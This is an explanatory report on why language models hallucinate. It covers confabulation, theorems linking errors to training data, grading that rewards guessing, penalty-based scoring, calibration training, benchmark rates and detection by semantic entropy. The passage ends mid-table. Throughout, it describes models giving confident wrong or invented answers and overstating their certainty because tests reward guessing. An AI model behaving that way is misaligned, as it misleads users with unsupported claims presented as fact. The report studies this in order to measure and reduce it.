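# Unchallenged answers from a single language model: confabulation, unsupported claims and the case for adding a critic

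## What a confabulated or unsupported answer is

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Most of their answers are fluent, but some contain false or unsupported statements, written in the same tone as the rest. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to add a critic, a second step in which the same model or another one looks for faults in the draft before the user sees it.

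OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai completed his doctoral dissertation in 2001. According to OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the dissertation's title and got three different answers, all confident and wrong. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), instead reports that three chatbots, none of which searched the web, each gave one wrong title. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek named a 2005 Harvard thesis, and Meta's Llama named a 2007 MIT thesis.

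The discrepancy matters a little, because disagreement among three models is weaker evidence about any one of them than a model's disagreement with itself. The paper has a cleaner example of self-disagreement. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

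Each of those dates is a false claim, and showing that requires a fact from outside the conversation. An unsupported claim is one that the evidence at hand does not back, whether or not it is true. A random guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365, and if DeepSeek-V3 had guessed correctly, its reply would have been true but still unsupported, because nothing in the prompt favored that date. The three replies are a confabulation because the model gave a different wrong answer each time to the same question. Each reply also expressed more certainty than the model had. Getting three different dates in three samples suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates, yet it gave each date without marking it as a guess.

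### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, pieces of words that are often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. The program appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a chatbot in its initial form as this next-token predictor applied repeatedly.

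The arithmetic is simple. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on:

P(answer | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Every factor measures how likely a token is given the tokens before it, not whether the resulting statement is true. Suppose that the first word drawn for Kalai's dissertation title is "Boosting", the name of a machine-learning technique. The likely continuations are then those that would follow it in the title of a machine-learning thesis, such as "Online Algorithms". The finished title looks right because each piece was probable given the pieces before it, but the procedure never compared it with a library catalogue. A different first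 word would have led to a different, equally well-formed title. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, draws the same contrast between predicting plausible continuations and retrieving verified facts.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the statistics of fitting a model to language, and to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They object to blaming word-by-word writing, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Word-by-word writing does explain why answers aren't checked automatically, because a check happens only if the model writes it out as further text or another program performs it.

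A model can sometimes get the right answer by writing out intermediate steps first. When the same researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out such steps, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. The steps help here because the word itself is in the prompt. R1 also produced the Harvard thesis of 2005, and intermediate steps could not have supplied the correct title because it was neither in the prompt nor recoverable from training.

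### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. The literature has no settled definition. OpenAI's post restricts the word to plausible falsehoods, while *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, applies it to any fluent text without factual support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. The word meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error in 40%, a departure from a source document in 21%, and an internal inconsistency in 4%. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review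 of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because their definitions differed.

An older distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The letter-count error is intrinsic, and the birthday error is extrinsic. A critic can catch an intrinsic hallucination by rereading the question carefully, but rereading doesn't help it catch an extrinsic one.

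Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". It needs its own category because accuracy does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports similar accuracy for two of its models, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%.

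A model may still make up an answer when the prompt allows it to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 33.6% still assigned the species to a knowledge group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. Because the species do not exist, every such reply is clearly a hallucination.

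Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A calibrated model gets about 80% of answers right when it gives them 80% confidence. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gave every date of the year an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday, it would be well calibrated but would not help anyone find the date. In practice, models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated. Kim and colleagues asked for a percentage with each answer and found that models from several families attached high confidence to wrong answers. The percentage fell close to zero almost only when the model declined to answer, so it added little information beyond the wording of the response.

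### Two technical meanings of confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means producing false accounts to fill gaps in memory, without intent to deceive. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term and given it two conflicting meanings. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of the main paper for each meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answered KRASG12 "C", which is correct, and sometimes KRASG12 "D", which is not, despite identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. To detect confabulations,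 they sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still uses the term this way, for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations.

Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation only if the model stays wrong, and never expresses uncertainty, when the question is asked many times in different ways. They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without access to documents, on factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and five sampling settings. If any variant produced the correct answer, they labelled the original error a semantic illusion. If none did but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they labelled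 the error expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

| Behaviour of the model | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong at first, right on another try | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
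| Varying wrong answers, with "I don't know" on some tries | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

With three instructions that only demanded an answer, 62% of the initial errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction that invited "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. One sentence in the prompt could therefore turn most of the seemingly stubborn confabulations into admissions of doubt.

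The labels depend on how many paraphrases of a question are tried. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the researchers treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot retrieve. A question counts as a semantic illusion if even one paraphrase draws a correct reply. For the median question of this type, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five in thirty) and Llama 13% (about four in thirty). These correct replies are unlikely to be luck when the answer is an obscure name, but luck is more likely when only a handful of answers are plausible.

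From here on, this report follows Farquhar and colleagues in using "confabulation" for an arbitrary hallucination, one where the model may give a different wrong answer if asked again. A persistent error is one that survives every rewording of the question. Arbitrariness affects whether a critic can notice an error without outside help, and persistence affects whether a revision can correct it.

An error is easier to notice when a model's answers vary, because a second answer that differs is evidence against the first. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this check on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first;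 otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. The check would not catch an error that a model repeats word for word.

Hallucinations are harder to correct than to detect. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published detection or correction methods on their labelled questions. Seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and about 4% of the persistent errors. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge did clearly better on persistent errors. They still corrected only about 20%, which suggests that the outside material often lacked the needed fact.

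One could object that the result is circular, since the label already means that rewording fails. The researchers reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that methods which do not reword anything show the same gap. This reply is convincing for techniques that act on a model's internal states, but weaker for techniques that draw more samples, because the labelling procedure had already done much the same. The test also covers only two small models and short factual questions.

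### Draft, review and revision

In a pipeline with a critic, a model called the writer drafts an answer to the question. The critic receives the question and the draft, sometimes with further material, and returns a verdict or a list of faults. The writer then uses the criticism to revise the draft, or the system abstains. Some systems repeat the cycle until the critic accepts the draft. Papers also call the writer a generator, executor or actor, and the critic a reviewer, verifier or judge.

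The critic's recall is the share of wrong drafts that it rejects, and a false rejection is the rejection of a right draft. A revision can repair a wrong answer, damage a right one, or miscorrect, which means replacing one wrong answer with another. In an invented example, a critic reviews 100 drafts, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. It rejects 20 of the wrong drafts, a recall of 50%, and 6 of the right ones. If the writer then repairs 8 of the 20 and damages 3 of the 6, the final count is 65 right and 35 wrong. If the system instead abstains on every rejection, it returns 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and leaves 26 questions unanswered.

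Pipelines differ mainly in who reviews the draft and what information the reviewer has. In self-critique, the model reviews its own draft without new information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one version, chain-of-verification, in which the model fact-checks its draft before finalising it. In the example of Kalai's dissertation, the same trained model that invented the title would check it, with only the question and the title to work from.

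A critic that is a different model has had different training. In the test with three chatbots, their titles conflicted, so a comparison would have exposed a problem, but none of the three could have supplied the real title. A critic that can consult a search engine, a database or a document could settle the matter with one library record. Developers can also train a critic specifically to find faults. It might learn to flag an exact title given without a source, which would mark the claim as unsupported without correcting it.

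In debate, two or more models defend rival answers or criticize each other's, and a judge or a vote decides. If those three chatbots had debated the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three titles would have been invented, and a judge who couldn't check a catalogue would have had to choose by the quality of the argument.

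## Why training and grading reward a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues explain guesses such as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays in two steps, one for each stage of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and they prove that errors follow from this training objective. In post-training, developers adjust the model with further examples and rewards, partly so that it makes fewer false claims. Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler argument, based on test scores, for why the errors persist after this stage.

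### Pretraining: writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof compares two tasks, the first of which is writing text. Kalai and colleagues assume that there are finitely many plausible texts and split them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. They also assume that the training data contain no errors, to show that a model will produce errors even then.

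The other task is judging whether a text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge here. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Call the judge's share of mistakes err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem is then:

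err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts a false text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge's other mistake is to reject a valid text. The model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training data, with a discrepancy of δ. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the total must fall on errors.

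The term δ measures a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, not the confidence it states in words. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability could lower its training loss by rescaling their probabilities.

The bound can be tight, as it is for birthdays. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

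Spelling is different because it follows learnable patterns. A good model can judge it almost perfectly, so the theorem forces hardly any errors. An intermediate case is a pattern that exists but that a given kind of model cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of". It therefore cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time.

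### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem deals with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which:

err ≥ sr − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

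Kalai and colleagues state this as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower this bound noticeably unless the data set is very large. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is about 12 points at N = 1 million, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. At N = 100 million, the guarantee rises to about 18%. Both figures are before subtracting δ.

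The theorem's proof builds on an estimator that Alan Turing devised for a different problem. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. Singletons in the training data therefore indicate how often the model will face a question whose answer it never saw. The theorem is not a claim that models forget what they have read once. Kalai and colleagues describe a method that nearly reaches the bound even though it memorises every answer in the training data, including the singletons. It makes errors only when it guesses about people it has not encountered in that data.

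The analysis makes several strong assumptions, namely that correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails. They allow the data to contain replies of "I don't know", so adding such replies to the training text would not remove the pressure. In the 2026 journal version, they report that later empirical work by others largely supports the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

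The singleton rate does not explain every invented fact. Models have often invented references, even though real ones usually appear in many places because authors publicise their books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is a different cause from missing data, and they do not measure its effect.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program with a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of language, with a large δ, but that is allowed after pretraining. This raises the question of why post-training doesn't teach models to decline more often.

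### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, guessing an unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing has the higher expected score on any question, because some answer always has a positive chance of being correct. This is also true for a model with a search engine whenever the search fails to settle the question.

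Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests from popular model rankings. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a passable reply that contains false statements.

In the SimpleQA results from the previous section, o4-mini is two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but subtracting one point for each error gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

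Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores shape model behaviour because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods, and each choice works against a model that admits ignorance. They did not test this by training two copies of a model under different grading rules and comparing them. But some training uses right-or-wrong grading directly. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, developers often reward a model for a correct final answer and give it no credit for declining to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as standard practice and as an incentive to guess.

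Better knowledge reduces confident guessing but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's blog post that some questions have no available answer, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

### A stated threshold for answering

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question itself. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

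With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, which has no penalty for wrong answers, its expected score is +0.6, so it answers.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
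|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

School examinations have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance examinations, and candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models in the established tests that developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would have little effect while all the other tests still reward guessing.

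The journal version also tested stated penalties on SimpleQA, using the four models from its two-answer consistency check. The models abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold, and they scored better when it stated the penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question without the penalty in the prompt and 0.18 with it, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. An instruction never to abstain raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so ordinary grading had apparently been lowering that model's score for abstaining.

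The trial also tested whether the remedy would change which methods developers adopt. Under ordinary grading, the two-answer check looks harmful. For example, it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. Under stated penalties, it raised every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

### How much of this is new, and do models follow the rule?

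The scoring rule is old. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often trace it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to decide, given the penalties for an error and for a refusal. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed the idea in 2010 into selective prediction, where a system tries to make few errors on the questions it chooses to answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that error penalties are an established idea, and they name an earlier paper that had already put explicit penalties into prompts. Their singleton theorem also extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala. Their own contributions are the reduction to judging validity and the proposal to state penalties in mainstream tests. Decades of work on refusal have not changed how people grade language models, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to rankings that use accuracy.

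A more serious difficulty is that a model has to understand and apply the rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this with two public sets of short factual questions on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

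Without the line, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. For up to 40% of the questions put to one version, no fixed belief could explain when it answered and when it abstained. For instance, it might decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything. On 50 questions, the prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The models hardly used the probability or the rule, averaging 0.037 on a measure where a strict rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0.

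Moon worked alone, and his 12 versions are closely related, since two of the four models share nearly the same post-training recipe. All are far smaller than the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' trial, which abstained more as the threshold rose. Larger models probably follow a stated threshold better, but still not well. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. His results don't refute the argument about incentives, but they show that a rise in abstentions after a change of prompt may be a response to the wording alone.

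The remedy also has limits that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbot users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably in autumn", and counts a small error the same as a dangerous one.

### Training with penalties

If grading teaches models to guess, penalizing wrong answers should teach them to stop. Wu and colleagues, from ByteDance and two universities, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each math problem in training, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and applied the matching penalty.

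In these preliminary runs the method failed. The model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong guesses are not penalized, and often scored below a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. It still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. Its errors became rarer during training mainly because it answered less. Wu and colleagues blame the random thresholds, which they say made the training target too noisy for the model to learn one consistent policy.

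Their second method moved the threshold out of the model. The model now gives an answer together with a number p, its confidence, and a separate rule withholds the answer if p is below t. To train this, they averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. If every threshold counts equally, the average works out to:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong

Under this rule, a model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of problem earns an average of 1.2p − p² when it states confidence p. Stating 100% earns 0.20, stating 60% earns 0.36, and stating 0% earns nothing. The average is always highest when the stated confidence equals the true rate. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and it rewards honest reports of confidence.

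This version worked much better. Wu and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong answers over the whole range of thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the small model's ratio improved by a factor of about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2. On SimpleQA, which it was not trained for, the small model had a calibration error similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could answer far fewer of the questions correctly.

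The comparison with GPT-5 makes the small model look somewhat better than it is. The measure is relative to each model's own starting point, and a model that makes many errors has more to filter out. The training was also on mathematics, the subject of the test with the largest gap. The SimpleQA result is more informative, because it suggests that a model can learn to judge its own reliability separately from learning facts.

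Moon reviews other attempts, which had mixed results. One group trained a single model on varying penalties, and it responded only weakly to them, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external rule when penalties were high. Another group found that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can produce a model that always abstains. In Moon's own training runs, OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, did not learn to consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training. A later variant, trained on four thresholds, answered less often as the threshold rose but failed the test Moon had specified in advance.

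An external rule depends on a usable confidence figure. Moon built one from the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being true, adjusted using questions whose answers he knew. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule beat the simple "I abstain" instruction when he adjusted the figure on questions from the same sets as the test. When he adjusted it on one set and applied it to the other, the rule did worse than the instruction at 0.75. The next section covers the separate problem of whether a model's stated confidence reflects its internal probabilities.

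### AA-Omniscience and current hallucination rates

One widely reported benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, now subtracts points for errors. Its 6,000 questions, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. In the terms used above, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

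At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones. In a copy of the ranking from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark as one of ten components in version 4.2 of its general Intelligence Index, which partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for headline scores that penalize errors.

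Knowing more and guessing less both raise the score, so the rise from 4.8 to 44 does not show how much each contributed. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, but ranks second overall to GPT-6 Astra, so Astra must have given fewer wrong answers. Fable 5.1's score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. With the same answers and a penalty of 3, it would score about −5, slightly worse than a program that always abstains, although it might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

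Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, a name that is easy to misread. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 in its "xhigh" setting had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% in spring 2026. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions (86% of the 43% it did not get right), not 86%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%.

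A model with high accuracy and a high hallucination rate therefore answers many questions correctly but rarely declines to answer when it doesn't have the answer. The same website lists lower hallucination rates for two competing models of the time, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is good. The lowest rate in the September 2026 ranking, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate can also mislead when comparing models. For example, if one model were right on 90% of questions and wrong on 8%, and another were right on 20% and wrong on 24%, their hallucination rates would be 80% and 30%, but the second would give three times as many wrong answers.

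For someone reading a single answer, the more useful figure is how often the model is wrong when it answers. On this test, excluding partial answers, that was about 39% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% for Claude Fable 5.1. The questions are deliberately hard, and everyday questions would produce lower figures.

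## How a model's uncertainty is lost in its wording

A reader cannot tell from an overall error rate which answers to doubt. A model's internal activity, or how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, often contains information that would help, but a single answer rarely conveys it.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered or blocked parts of a model's internal activity at different points in its reply to trace how it produces a figure for its confidence. They found that the model automatically formed a confidence signal while answering, stored it at the first position after the answer, and retrieved it when the prompt asked for a figure. The stored signal also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so it reflects more than how fluent the answer is. But a figure based on a real signal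 can still be far too high, and most tests of stated confidence find that it is.

### Semantic entropy

The probability of a model's answer, the product of token probabilities given earlier, is an obvious measure of its doubt, but it depends on both the model's doubt about the facts and the number of ways to word the answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens, so a model that divides its probability among them looks unsure even though all three give the same answer. Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect confabulations, measures only how probability is spread over meanings.

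The method starts by having the model answer the same question ten times, with nothing changed but the random seed. Another model then sorts the answers by meaning. It judges whether one answer implies the other, given the question, and whether the reverse also holds. If both do, the two answers go into the same group. The last step turns the group sizes into a single number. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

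semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. This is a simplified version that only counts answers. The main version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to them, and the two perform about equally well.

In an invented example using the earlier question of what the drug Sotorasib targets, six of the ten answers name KRASG12C, which is correct, three name KRASG12D, and one names EGFR, the target of other cancer drugs. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the sum.

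| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name KRASG12C (right) | 0 |
| Six KRASG12C, three KRASG12D, one EGFR | 0.90 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |
| All ten name KRASG12D (wrong) | 0 |

A system can abstain, warn the user or search for evidence when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, using six models released in 2023 and 400 test questions from each of five sets. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping by meaning, and 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "True"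 when asked whether its answer was true.

Longer answers need an extra step because they contain many claims. For 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This worked better overall than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

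The grouping step can separate answers that are compatible. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. The amount of computation is another drawback. *Semantic entropy* requires several answers to every question, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons between meanings grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, although the original procedure needs fewer comparisons when many answers agree.

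### Errors that repeat

The last row of the table shows a kind of error the method misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to confabulations.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much the blind spot matters by drawing 15 more samples for each wrong answer from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They labelled an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, so in several tests the wrong answers looked safer than the right ones.

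That result is partly built in, because the researchers used agreement between samples both to define the errors and to detect them. But other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on them, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors. A small classifier that used the model's internal states scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when its training and test questions came from the same set. So the internal states contain some trace of the error even when every sample agrees, but detecting it requires labelled examples.

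The problem may be relatively worse in larger models. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues do not establish why self-consistent errors occur, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause.

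### Stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computing. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tried this on eight sets of questions and found that most of the stated figures were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much like the figures people use in conversation. For GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an early open chatbot, the average calibration error exceeded 0.377, or 37.7 percentage points. To compute this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

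*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) found the same pattern when models rated their confidence in their explanations of their own answers. The ratings were almost always 100%. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, reported that the ratings in that work averaged 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. The 2023 paper also estimated confidence from how much the explanations varied under repeated sampling and small perturbations. Unlike the ratings, this estimate was informative. It was higher when the answer was right and when the explanation was more faithful to the model's behaviour.

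These are old models, and newer ones do somewhat better. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence. One test added increasingly strong notes to the prompt, up to a warning that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. The other replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

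| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Abstained, correct option removed | Stated confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
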